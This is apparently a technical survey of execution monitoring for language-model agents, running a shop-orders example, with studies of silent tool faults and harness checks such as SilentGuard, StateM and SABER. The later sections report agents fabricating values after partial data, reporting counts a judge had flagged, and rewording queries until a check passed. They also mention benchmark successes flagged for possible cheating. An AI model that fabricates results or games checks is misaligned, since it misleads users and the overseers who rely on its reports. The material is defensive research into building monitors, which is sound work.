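Many facts belong to several kernels, so PLANEX tests each fact at most once per search and, when a fact is false, rules out every kernel that contains it. Fikes designed the search this way to save the theorem prover's time. A language-model agent may need a tool call to check each fact, so avoiding repeated tests is useful there too.

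Fikes traces an imagined run in which the robot has to push three boxes together. Its map shows the first box in the wrong place, lacks another box and marks a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unknown box, photographs it and adds it to the map. It then fails to find the first box where the map shows it and takes another picture, which shows that this box is already next to the second, so PLANEX skips a push. At the closed door, PLANEX gets a new plan that takes the robot through two other doors, and afterwards it returns to the last step of the original plan.

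All of these recoveries depend on the robot detecting that something has happened. PLANEX tests kernels against the computer's model of the world, which changes only when an action routine bumps into an object, takes a picture or otherwise records new information. A harness can have the same weakness. If it records refunded(3) whenever the refund tool returns a success status, its last kernel will hold even if the payment provider never issued the refund. To avoid this, the harness has to check the shop's payment records before recording the fact.

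Even a monitor with perfect access to those records would have judged the orders run a success, because PLANEX takes the goal from the planner and order 5 does not appear in the table.

### Monitoring actions, plans and goals

PLANEX checks everything that the rest of the plan needs, but many systems check less. Action monitoring checks only whether the last action had its effects and whether the next action's preconditions hold. Plan monitoring checks the preconditions of the entire remaining plan. Lascarides notes in lecture slides on planning that an agent that monitors only actions carries on until something fails. An agent that monitors the whole plan can also benefit from lucky changes, as when the clerk's work on order 3 saved two steps.

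Suppose a customer wants to exchange order 3 for the same shoes in a larger size, and the last pair in that size sells while the agent is working. An agent that monitors actions finds order 3 active and unshipped, cancels it, and only then discovers that the larger size is sold out. An agent that monitors the plan would have discovered this before cancelling the order.

Error messages from tools are mostly a form of action monitoring, because they appear when an agent's next action can't run. In Lu and colleagues' kitchen, contamination didn't block any action, so it triggered no error message and remained, even though feedback helped the agent repair its other failures.

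Larger tasks in a plan can also have their own conditions. Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder (2019), in *Is Everything Going According to Plan?*, give an example from a strategy game. An army can move out of a region as long as it has a unit there, but the larger task requires the player to control the region, meaning the opponent has no units in it. If an enemy unit arrives, the army can still move out, but the task's condition is false. An agent that checks conditions at both levels can react before it commits to avoidable moves.

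Goal monitoring tests the goal condition directly, whatever the plan contains. For example, it can check the rule that no order may remain both unshipped and active. This check doesn't use the agent's list of subgoals, so a subgoal missing from that list can't affect the result.

The goal itself can also become outdated. Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020), in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*, study agents that change their goals when events don't match their expectations. In their example, a naval convoy on a delivery meets an unidentified vessel. Turning back, or waiting while the escorts investigate, might be better than taking a new route to the same destination. The orders agent faces the same situation if a customer writes during the run to say that she wants to keep order 4.

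### Expectations and planned observations

An expectation states what the agent should find if everything is going well. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compare several methods of deriving expectations. The table applies four of these methods to the orders run, just after the agent has refunded order 3 and before it cancels order 4.

| Kind of expectation | What the agent checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
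| Immediate: effects of the last action and preconditions of the next | Order 3 is refunded. Order 4 is active and unshipped. | Someone has reinstated order 3. |
| Informed: accumulated effects of all actions so far | Order 3 is cancelled and refunded. | Someone has cancelled order 1. |
| Goal regression: everything the remaining steps and the goal need | The kernel before cancel(4), including the facts about orders 1 and 2 | Anything that neither the plan nor the stated goal mentions |
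| State: the whole predicted state | Every fact in the model | Anything outside the model |

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues show the weakness of immediate expectations with an agent that has to switch on several beacons while an opponent switches one off again after the agent has moved on. Each action succeeds, so an agent that checks only its latest action never detects this. Checking the whole state would reveal that the beacon is off, but it would also flag mud far from the agent's route.

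Informed expectations avoid most of this irrelevant detail. An earlier paper by Dannenhauer and Munoz-Avila, *Raising Expectations in GDA Agents Acting in Dynamic Environments*, introduced expectations that validate the plan's overall course without comparing the complete state. In the experiments that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues summarise, agents with informed expectations did less sensing than agents that checked whole states, and still achieved all their goals. The method can miss parts of the goal that were already true at the start, such as the instruction to leave orders 1 and 2 alone. No action makes this condition true, so it never enters the accumulated effects.

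Goal regression covers that gap and uses the same calculation as PLANEX's kernels, but it requires an explicit goal and a complete plan. An agent that works in a ReAct loop or from a to-do list often lacks one or both. Informed expectations, together with a separate list of facts that must not change, are more practical for such agents.

Expectations should also allow for normal variation in results. A refund tool may correctly return "completed" or "pending", so the monitor should accept both and check again later if the result is "pending". For quantities, a range is often better than a single number. Dannenhauer and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle that checks that its speed stays within bounds, because an exact prediction would cause constant false alarms. A shop's agent could similarly allow a difference of a few cents on a refund in another currency.

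Someone also has to decide when to check the run, and Doyle, Atkinson and Doshi (1986) automated this for a robot in *Generating Perception Requests and Expectations to Verify the Execution of Plans*. Their program analysed a finished plan, inserted requests for sensor readings at suitable points and generated the values that the sensors should return. The equivalent for the orders agent is a plan step that reads the payment record for order 3 and compares it with the expected amount. The agent could also have checked the order list this way. If the account page showed a count of five orders, the agent could have expected five records and treated a list of four as a mismatch.

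Observations take time and money, and Dannenhauer and colleagues show that choosing the cheapest adequate set is PSPACE-hard, so an efficient method that works in every case is very unlikely to exist. According to *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, the value of an observation depends on how likely it is to change the plan and on how good the best plan would be without it. A driver, for example, gains most from hearing about a traffic jam before turning onto the jammed road. The orders agent gains most from checking an order's shipping status immediately before cancelling it.

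### Faults that no observation can reveal

Extra checks are useless if they would return the same results with or without the fault. *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995) formalises this idea. It models a machine's behaviour as a sequence of events, only some of which an observer can see. A fault is diagnosable if there is a number *m* such that, once the fault has occurred and at least *m* more events have followed, every possible sequence with the same visible part also contains the fault. An observer who waits that long can be certain that the fault has occurred. The fault is not diagnosable if a faulty machine and a healthy one can produce identical observations for as long as anyone watches.

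Suppose one account holds four orders and another holds five, and the tool lists only the first four orders in each. Every call in the orders run returns the same result for both accounts, so the trajectory doesn't reveal which one the agent was working on. A more capable model reviewing the same trajectory could at most recognise that both accounts were possible.

Unlike Sampath and colleagues' passive observer, an agent can choose what to ask, so it can distinguish the two accounts if some sequence of available calls would return different results for them. Requesting a second page or a total count would distinguish them, and asking the customer might. If the agent has no such option, the developers can make the fault diagnosable for any model by adding the total number of records to the tool's result.

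The unwanted parcel also distinguishes the two accounts, but by the time it arrives, it is too late to cancel order 5. A useful test of a tool set is whether it lets the agent detect each important fault in time to act on it.

### How undetected errors accumulate

Monitoring becomes more important as runs get longer. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability *e*, and the monitor catches a fraction *c* of the errors, which the agent then corrects. The chance that a step leaves an undetected error is *e*(1 − *c*), so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − *e*(1 − *c*). If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all *n* of them without an undetected error is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one undetected error is therefore

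1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, a 100-step run has a 63% chance of at least one undetected error without a monitor, and a 9.5% chance with a monitor that catches 90% of errors. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a monitor that catches 99% of errors. With the 90% monitor, the chance reaches 63% again at 1,000 steps, so the monitor allows runs about ten times as long at the same risk.

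False alarms also accumulate. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, a run of 100 steps produces about two false alarms on average, and 86% of runs have at least one. The same run contains one real error on average, and the monitor catches 90% of real errors. About two in three alarms are therefore false, and a person responding to them may soon stop checking them closely.

An undetected error doesn't always ruin the job, so the formula tends to overstate the failure rate. The formula can also understate the rate, because it applies the same detection rate to every error. If a fifth of the errors can't be diagnosed with the available tools, no monitor that uses those tools can catch more than 80% of the errors.

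The assumption of independent steps with a constant error rate is also doubtful. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) begins with the same arithmetic for a model without a monitor. A model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ, so its success rate falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. Such a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%.

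The next experiments tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no outside knowledge. In the main experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its runs. A constant error rate would produce that result only if accuracy were about 95.5% per step or lower, which doesn't fit an almost perfect first step.

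Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately, so a wrong total at one turn did not automatically make the next turn wrong. Accuracy still fell over successive turns. To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text was one cause. Accuracy fell further when they put more wrong answers into the history. The models, including larger ones, were more likely to make mistakes after seeing their own.

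Models that reasoned before answering did not show this second effect. They could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed over 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, managed 432. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100. Those were the leading models of 2025, and newer ones may make far fewer errors per step. The task is also simpler than an agent's job, with no tools that can return misleading results.

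The two causes affect monitoring differently. A decline due to length raises the chance of a first error late in the run. If the error rate rose steadily from 1% at the first step to 3% at the hundredth, the chance of at least one undetected error would be 87% without a monitor and 18% with a monitor that catches 90% of errors. The effect of earlier mistakes starts only after the first one, so it mainly makes errors cluster in the same runs. Catching and correcting an error may not be enough, however, because a wrong answer left in the text that the model reads can make later steps less reliable. For models with this weakness, the harness should remove the mistake from the working context and keep it in a separate log.

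### Monitoring in current agents

Three systems from 2026 implement these ideas for language-model agents. They differ in how much of the monitoring depends on the model's own judgement.

*C-World* is an environment for testing and training agents, with 5,571 tools from 204 common applications. Xi, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that agents without guidance often stopped too early, so they used the same language model as both planner and actor. The planner breaks the task into a graph of subgoals before the run starts, and the actor chooses and calls tools. After each step, the planner compares the result with the current subgoal and marks that subgoal "Complete" or "Pending". The run ends when every subgoal is complete, or earlier if the agent reaches a turn limit or repeatedly does nothing.

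In this design, the tool results come from the environment, but the model writes the list of subgoals and marks each one "Complete". The planner works from the actor's trajectory. In the orders run, it would have seen four records, two cancellations and two refunds, and marked everything complete. Xi and colleagues tested nine models and found that they planned well but often broke the task's constraints, which caused more failures than incorrect tool calls did. The planner can easily omit a constraint such as "leave the other orders alone" from its list of subgoals, and it can't check a condition that isn't on the list.

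*StateM* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the harness more authority. It divides a task into phases and describes them in a runbook, a readable file that also contains the rules for moving between phases. The agent uses ordinary commands to request a move to the next phase, and the harness refuses if the exit conditions are not met. The harness directly evaluates conditions that can run as code, such as a test or a check that a file exists. If a condition requires judgement, the agent attests that it is met, and the harness records the statement for possible review. Qin and colleagues say explicitly that this statement is not independent verification.

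For the orders job, a developer could have written the rule about active, unshipped orders as a database query and used it as an exit condition. StateM would then have kept the agent from finishing. If the condition had instead read "all relevant orders are handled", the agent would have attested to it, believing it was true.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, StateM raised GPT-5.5's score from 83.1% to 92.1%. With GPT-5.6 Sol it scored 95.3%, or 93.3% if the nine successes that reviewers flagged for possible cheating count as failures. On business tasks, average success rose from 86.1% to 91.7% on the set that Qin and colleagues used to develop the runbooks, but only from 84.7% to 85.2% on a separate set. Within the separate set, success rose by about ten points on two types of task that suited the runbooks well. Enforced checks seem to help most when someone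 has already seen the kind of failure they prevent.

*Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (Wang, Peng and Wang, 2026) describes a system that links a task's requirements to the evidence for them. The system stores each requirement in the exact words of the instruction and each piece of evidence with the tool call that produced it. A tool call can specify which requirement it serves. If it doesn't, or if the specification is ambiguous, the system leaves the evidence unassigned rather than guessing from similar wording. Before every decision, the agent receives a short view that groups relevant evidence by requirement.

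The evidence comes from the environment, but the model decides which requirement each call serves and whether the evidence is sufficient. Wang and colleagues state that a link doesn't guarantee that the evidence is true or that the requirement has been met. The graph would have kept the customer's word "every" visible to the orders agent, which might have prompted it to ask whether the list was complete. But it would also have shown two successful refunds under that requirement, which could have suggested that the requirement was met.

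The graph raised GPT-5.6-luna's average success rate on three benchmarks from 44.5% with a plain ReAct loop to 50.2%. DeepSeek-v4-flash's average rose from 43.8% to 45.9%, but its success rate on the search benchmark BrowseComp-Plus fell from 68.2% to 62.7%. These are task success rates, so they don't show how often the graph exposed cases where the agent wrongly treated a requirement as satisfied.

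### Where to put the checks

If a monitor can't check everything, it makes sense to start with actions that change something. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. The study compared the number of state-changing actions in each run with the number in a successful reference run, and did the same for actions that only gather information. It then used logistic regression to estimate how each kind of difference affected the odds of success.

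Each extra or missing state-changing action reduced the odds of success by 55% to 92% on retail tasks and by 87% to 96% on airline tasks, depending on the model. For information-gathering actions, the reduction was 1% to 19%, and it was not statistically significant in three of the six comparisons. With Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, an 80% chance of success would fall to about 14% after one extra or missing state-changing action, but only to about 76% after one extra or missing information-gathering action.

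State-changing actions made up just 14% to 18% of all steps, so SABER interrupts the agent only before these actions. A second model describes the proposed action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. SABER also reminds the agent of the main rules at that point and filters the conversation so that old confirmations don't displace useful information. With Qwen3-Thinking, these measures together improved success by about 11% on a corrected version of the retail tasks and 7% on SWE-bench Verified. A simulated user gave the confirmations on τ-bench, but a real customer may start to approve requests without reading them.

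Selective checks also reduce false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, checking only the 16 steps that change something in a 100-step run will raise about 0.3 false alarms, compared with about two if it checks every step. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests also ranking steps by how serious a mistake would be, how easily someone could reverse it and how much freedom the agent has. By that standard, a refund or a deletion should get a stricter check than a draft in a test environment.

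However, SABER's regression doesn't show that lookups are harmless. τ-bench scores a run by the final state of the database, which only state-changing actions can alter, so an extra or missing change nearly always produces a failure, whatever caused it. In the orders run, a correct reference would contain six changes, and the agent made four. The regression would count two missing changes, but the agent missed them because it never looked up the second page of the list.

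A check before each change would also have missed this omission. The customer would have confirmed the cancellation and refund of order 3, then those of order 4. Nobody would have asked about order 5, because the agent never proposed to do anything with it. Cuadron and colleagues' safeguard is therefore much weaker against omitted actions than against wrong ones. A single confirmation listing the whole job might do better, since a customer who reads "I will cancel orders 3 and 4" could point out that order 5 is missing.

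To catch omissions, the agent needs checks in two other places. After any lookup that supports a claim about "every" or "none", it should confirm that the result is complete before acting on it. Just before the closing message, the harness can test the goal condition. That test should not rely on the tool that produced the original list, because the tool might return the same four orders again.

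## When a tool reports success but returns the wrong result

Execution monitoring works only if the agent's observations are accurate. A silent fault makes a tool return a plausible result that looks successful but doesn't answer the request. An agent that checks its work against that result will usually find no discrepancy.

In the orders run, looking up orders 3 and 4 again reveals nothing wrong. Calling the listing tool again returns the same four orders, none of which is both active and unshipped, so even the goal condition seems to hold. Each result is accurate for the orders it covers, but none establishes that the account holds only four orders.

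### Silent faults in real tools

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) tested 15 public research APIs, the interfaces through which programs query databases. They sent each API requests with plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name. Ten of the 15 ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count with HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success. The chemistry database ChEMBL returned 2,921,148 when the correct count was 4,225.

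Three APIs silently dropped a filter when its value contained a typo. Of the 14 APIs that the team could test for page limits, six returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error, which is one way order 5 could go missing. In total, 11 of the 15 APIs had at least one silent fault.

Commercial services behave similarly. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched one such service for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees and got 28,417 results. When they wrote the range with a hyphen instead of a comma, they got 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. When they wrote "vice_president" instead of "vp", they got none.

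Li and colleagues then sent malformed values to services from 27 vendors. Excluding values that the services interpreted correctly, all 111 that broke a machine-readable rule produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently. Nearly all the errors came from a gateway that checked requests before they reached the vendors. The team is affiliated with the company that owns the gateway. The explanation for the silent failures doesn't depend on the company, though, because no automatic validator can enforce a rule stated only in prose.

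Results can also lose information on the way from the database to the agent. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) reports 91 confirmed silent failures in 198 test cases on 15 biological databases. It traces 52 to the API and 25 to the wrapper, the code that connects the API to the agent. Missing data or fields were the most common problem. In one case, the API for an electron-microscopy archive capped its results, and the agent presented them as complete.

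These studies were designed to find faults, so their figures don't measure how often an ordinary tool call fails silently. But they show that a success status is weak evidence that a tool has answered the request.

### Noticing errors and noticing wrong content

Agents are much better at noticing an error message than a wrong value. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 tasks and injected a single fault into a run. The agents treated an explicit tool error as a problem in 91.3% of runs, compared with 58.8% when the tool returned a well-formed but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of comparable cases where the call had worked, so some of that 58.8% probably reflects general caution.

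Some of Kraishan's wrong values came with a clue, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity or a list that had been longer earlier in the run, but the list of four orders has none. Telling agents to check every result didn't help. In the two Claude models given this instruction, detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had a model call a tool that never returned a usable value. When the tool returned an error status, Gemini 2.5 Flash never misled the user under a typical deployment prompt. When the tool returned an "ok" status with "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, the model either presented a value anyway or gave a false reason for declining in 45.3% of cases. The rate was 3.5% when the tool's response visibly broke off before the value.

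Sethi and colleagues then required the model to write, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded. Across all fault types, misleading answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. The model could tell that retrieval had failed because the requested value was visibly missing or unusable. The orders agent received four complete records, so it would have written "OK".

### Accepting bad data at first contact

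Kaynar and colleagues studied what agents do after a wider range of faults. Their testbed has real files, databases and a local web server, so many of its errors are ones that real software produces. Each of its 30 tasks has a known answer and an alternative route if the obvious one fails. The researchers ran four agents under nine fault types, with 2,100 faulted runs in total, and sorted the outcomes into correct answers, honest failures and fabrications. A fabrication here is any wrong or unsupported value that the agent presents as fact.

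Overall, 17.3% of runs ended in fabrication, ranging from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool denied permission, 15.3% of runs ended in fabrication and 78.1% in honest failure, but when it returned partial data, 38.3% ended in fabrication. The rate for data that was actually incomplete is probably higher, because in 101 of the 324 partial-data runs the fault either never occurred or changed nothing.

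"Fabrication" is a harsh word for some of these answers. The agent that totalled half a revenue table, for example, correctly added the rows it had. Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying mistake silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives them, without retrying or flagging the problem, and bases its answer on them.

The evidence is against the alternative explanation that agents make things up after repeated failures, when they are running out of steps. After partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of retrying, however, because partial data doesn't look like a failure, so those runs fall into the group with few retries.

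A cleaner experiment kept the tool, the faulty call and its persistence the same and varied only the returned content:

| Returned content | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| Valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| Explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Replacing partial data with a denial cut fabrication by more than half and raised correct answers by 18.5 percentage points, while honest failures barely changed. Apparently the agents could find the alternative route but were less likely to look for it when the first one seemed to have worked. The change made little difference for the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which fabricated in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a denial.

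Kaynar and colleagues also removed the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before each action. The rate of correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, but fabrication rose to 25.6% overall, and on partial data it rose from 38% to 52%. Writing out its reasoning seems to give an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete.

Kraishan's results seem to conflict with those of Kaynar and colleagues, since reasoning models flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. But Kraishan compared separate models, while Kaynar and colleagues changed how the same model worked. Kraishan also counted a fault as detected only if the agent mentioned it, so the count may miss faults that a model detected but didn't mention.

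An honesty prompt instructed agents to report unavailable data and state only values they had obtained from a tool. It reduced fabrication to 13.7%, with most of the reduction in cases where the tool returned an explicit error. When the tool returned partial data, fabrication went from 38% to 40%, because an agent that treats partial data as complete has no reason to apply the instruction.

### A four-stage check of the answer

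Since instructions weren't enough, Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, supervised the agent's steps once an error had appeared. The monitor also checked the final answer in four stages:

1. **Grounding.** Code extracts the main values from the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. **Restatement.** If the answer contains no checkable value, the monitor asks the agent to state its result again.
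3. **Recalculation.** If the task calls for a sum, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch. This runs before the grounding stage can reject the answer, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
4. **Drift.** A language model checks whether the answer addresses the question that the user asked.

After a rejection, the agent gets a correction and may submit once more. Most of the checking runs as code because an earlier version, which relied on a language model to spot fabrication, rejected many correct answers. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

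| Condition | Correct, all faults | Fabricated, all faults | Fabricated, partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| No chain of thought | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |
| Honesty prompt | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor without the drift stage | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

The full monitor improved both overall figures, although it made Claude Haiku 4.5 lose some correct answers. The monitor helped least with partial data. One reason is that the supervising model waited for an error, which partial data doesn't produce. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, the monitor never acted.

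The revenue example shows why the answer check also misses these cases. The agent answers $32,000, and the recalculation matches because code that adds up the retrieved rows gets the same total. The answer addresses the right question, so the drift stage does not flag it, and the check approves a figure that is $16,750 too low.

All four stages compare the answer with the task and the tool results. They can catch a number that the agent invented or miscalculated, but they rely on the retrieved rows being correct, and nothing in those rows shows that others are missing. A report stating that orders 3 and 4 were refunded is also grounded, because every statement matches a tool result.

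### Testing the tool with further queries

The system that Dip and colleagues built, SilentGuard, tests the tool result before the agent relies on it. It uses invariants, properties that must hold if the tool works correctly, whatever the right answer is. Their main example concerns counts. If *N* is the number of records that satisfy a condition, then

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*).

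Suppose a catalogue contains 150 tumour samples, of which 90 passed quality control and 60 did not. The agent queries the catalogue for the number that passed. The harness then sends two more queries, one for the number that did not pass and one for the total number of tumour samples, and checks whether the passed and not-passed counts add up to the total.

| How the API behaves | Tumour and passed | Tumour and not passed | All tumour | Do the numbers add up? |
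|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 90 | 60 | 150 | Yes |
| Ignores the second condition | 150 | 150 | 150 | No |
| Never returns a count above 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Counts 10 "nearly passed" samples as passed | 100 | 50 | 150 | Yes, but the answer is wrong |

The harness can detect the second and third cases without knowing the right answer. It repeats the test for each condition in the query, because the API might ignore any of them. The method's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that a wrong count passes if the API makes the same mistake in every query.

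Depending on the request, the harness can also run other checks. It can reject a parameter that is missing from the API's published list, or change a filter's value and see whether the count changes. When the result is a list, it can check that every record meets the filter, that no record appears twice and that the list's length matches the reported total.

If a result fails a check, SilentGuard sends the request again. If the new result also fails an exact check, such as the count identity, the harness withholds the value. Other checks are patterns learned from earlier correct results, such as prices always being positive. These patterns can be wrong, so if the new result fails only learned checks, the harness shows the value with a warning.

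### Evidence, permission and enforcement

To find out which part of this design prevents wrong answers, Dip and colleagues gave seven open-weight models 36 tasks, such as counting the records in a 400-item catalogue that met two or three conditions. Six types of silent fault affected the catalogue, and each persisted throughout a run. The models' wrong answers varied with whether there was evidence of a fault, whether the agent had permission to say that it couldn't determine the count, and whether the harness enforced the verdict.

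| Evidence from extra queries | What the harness does with a suspect count | Permission to abstain | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Nothing | No | 74.0% |
| No | Nothing | Yes | 73.3% |
| No | Withholds it if a language-model judge objects | After withholding | 70.8% |
| Yes | Adds a warning | No | 70.1% |
| Yes | Adds a warning | Yes | 18.2% |
| Yes | Withholds it | After withholding | 1.7% |

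Permission and enforcement made little difference without evidence. The judge in the third row could block a count, but it was given only the task, the request and the response, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong number in a well-formed response.

Evidence also changed little when the judge's verdict was only advice. In another condition, the same judge saw the results of the extra queries and flagged 82.4% of faulted runs, but in 77.4% of the flagged runs, the agent reported the flagged count anyway. Warnings did affect the agents' stated confidence, which in an earlier version of the experiment fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, but most still gave a number.

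Permission to abstain had a large effect once there was evidence, but the effect varied by model. With both a warning and permission, the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% across models. With SilentGuard, it was at most 3.7% for any model. This low figure comes from a combination of measures. SilentGuard's message about a withheld count also includes permission to abstain, and if the agent still submits an unchecked count, the harness rejects it twice and then answers that the count can't be determined.

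Hiding the suspect number from the agent also seems to help. A version that left the number visible but accepted only counts that had passed the check gave wrong answers 8.8% of the time. In about half of those cases, the agent had kept changing its query until a count passed, then reported that count even though it answered a different question.

Without protection, three more capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, gave wrong answers in 59% to 89% of faulted runs. Warning the models and allowing them to abstain reduced the rate to 2.3% for Sol, but only to 35.9% for Terra and 45.1% for Luna. SilentGuard reduced it to 1.4% or less for all three. Developers who rely on warnings therefore have to retest them with each new model.

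A warning can be more useful if it includes what the agent should do next. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) attached warnings to tool results that broke learned patterns and listed other tools that could do the same job. Task completion rose from 10.9% to 28.1% on ToolMaze, a benchmark of tasks with faulty tools. The gain disappeared when they removed the list of alternative tools.

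Their method depends on the fault breaking a pattern. When Dip and colleagues tried it on the catalogue, it flagged only 3.5% of faulted runs, compared with 6.2% of fault-free ones, and 72.2% of answers under faults were still wrong. The list of four orders would probably go unflagged too, since each of its records looks normal.

### What SilentGuard costs and misses

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by declining to answer. On the faulted catalogue runs, it declined 95.8% of the time, and correct answers fell from 16.4% without it to 2.4% with it. On fault-free runs, it matched the unguarded agents' accuracy of 84.9%. If a quarter of runs had a silent fault, SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Unguarded agents would answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong.

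That trade is worthwhile when a wrong answer does serious harm, as when an agent refunds the wrong orders, but it may not be for a rough estimate. Dip and colleagues also tried automatic repair, having the harness compute the count another way. This recovered many correct answers on familiar faults, but on six new fault types the harness marked 49 wrong repairs as verified.

Sometimes the agent can recover by itself. Dip and colleagues gave agents documentation for nine real APIs with one filter name slightly wrong. A set of checks called SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% and raised correct ones from 3.5% to 69.5%. Nearly all the improvement came from the simplest check, which rejected the unknown parameter before the API could ignore it and listed the valid ones, so the agent could often correct its request. As in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment, agents that received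 an explicit error went on to find correct answers that they had not looked for when the result seemed plausible.

The extra queries, up to six for each filtered count in the catalogue, lengthened the average faulted run from 9.2 to 18.9 seconds. Repeating every call is simpler and worked better on ToolMaze's one-time faults, succeeding 60.4% of the time compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But it doesn't help when the same fault recurs, and it can duplicate a booking or payment.

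The count identity can also raise false alarms. Suppose an account holds five orders, two marked shipped, two marked unshipped and one with no status. A database may exclude the blank record from both groups, so the groups add up to four although every query worked as designed. A count that changes between queries causes the same problem.

The more serious limitation is that some faults satisfy the check. On the six new fault types, SilentGuard's harness, running without a model, reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%. All the remaining errors occurred where the identity held. When Dip and colleagues built an API that gave false but consistent answers, the check detected at most 2.8% of them.

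### Which check finds order 5

The reason the order is missing determines whether a check can find it. Suppose first that the listing tool returns at most four records per request. A request for all orders returns four, but a request for unshipped orders returns three, including order 5, and a request for shipped orders returns two. The last two requests return five orders in total, so the harness can detect that the list of four is incomplete.

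Now suppose order 5 is missing from the index the tool searches. The tool returns two unshipped orders, two shipped orders, and four when asked for all orders. These counts are consistent, so comparing them doesn't reveal that order 5 is missing.

| Check | Tool returns at most four records | Order 5 is missing from the index |
|---|---|---|
| Look up orders 3 and 4 again | Passes | Passes |
| Compare the agent's report with the tool results | Passes | Passes |
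| Check each listed record and look for duplicates | Passes | Passes |
| Compare the list's length with the reported total | Finds the gap if the total covers all pages | Passes if the total comes from the same index |
| Compare shipped plus unshipped with all orders | Finds the gap | Passes |
| Compare the list with the shop's payment records | Finds the gap | Finds the gap |

The easiest useful check is to compare the list's length with the total number of orders. If that total comes from the same faulty index, the harness needs an independent source, such as the payment records. These show five charges, including one for an order that isn't on the list.

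An agent that finds the gap still hasn't cancelled order 5. When Dip and colleagues' models had to list records instead of counting them, SilentGuard reduced wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5% on new fault types, but also reduced correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1%. For the shop, the immediate gain would be that the agent reports the failure.

### One deployed system over eight weeks

Injected faults show how agents react, but not how long a silent failure lasts in everyday use or who eventually finds it. Wu's study of his own personal-assistant system provides some evidence. He analysed 22 incidents, lasting between 13 hours and 60 days, in which the system was failing while its automated indicators showed no problem.

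The 13-hour incident began when the agent finished a task and wrote a note about it in HEARTBEAT.md. The agent treated this as an ordinary file, but the surrounding software used it as a control file. While the file contained text, the model replied to every message with a short acknowledgement code, which another component removed before delivery. The user received no replies, although every component was working as designed.

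Wu also examined whether his system's automated audit could have prevented the first 15 incidents. It would have fully caught none of them in advance and given a partial warning of two. No existing check covered the type of cause behind 12 of the incidents. He judged that the checks he added afterwards would prevent 13 of the 15 from recurring.

The figure of zero follows from how the study selected its cases. A fault that the audit stopped would not have become an incident, so the study could not have included it. The same selection explains why unit tests caught almost none of these failures. The 87% is a judgement by Wu and Claude, which helped him run the system and write the incident reports, and nobody independent classified the incidents.

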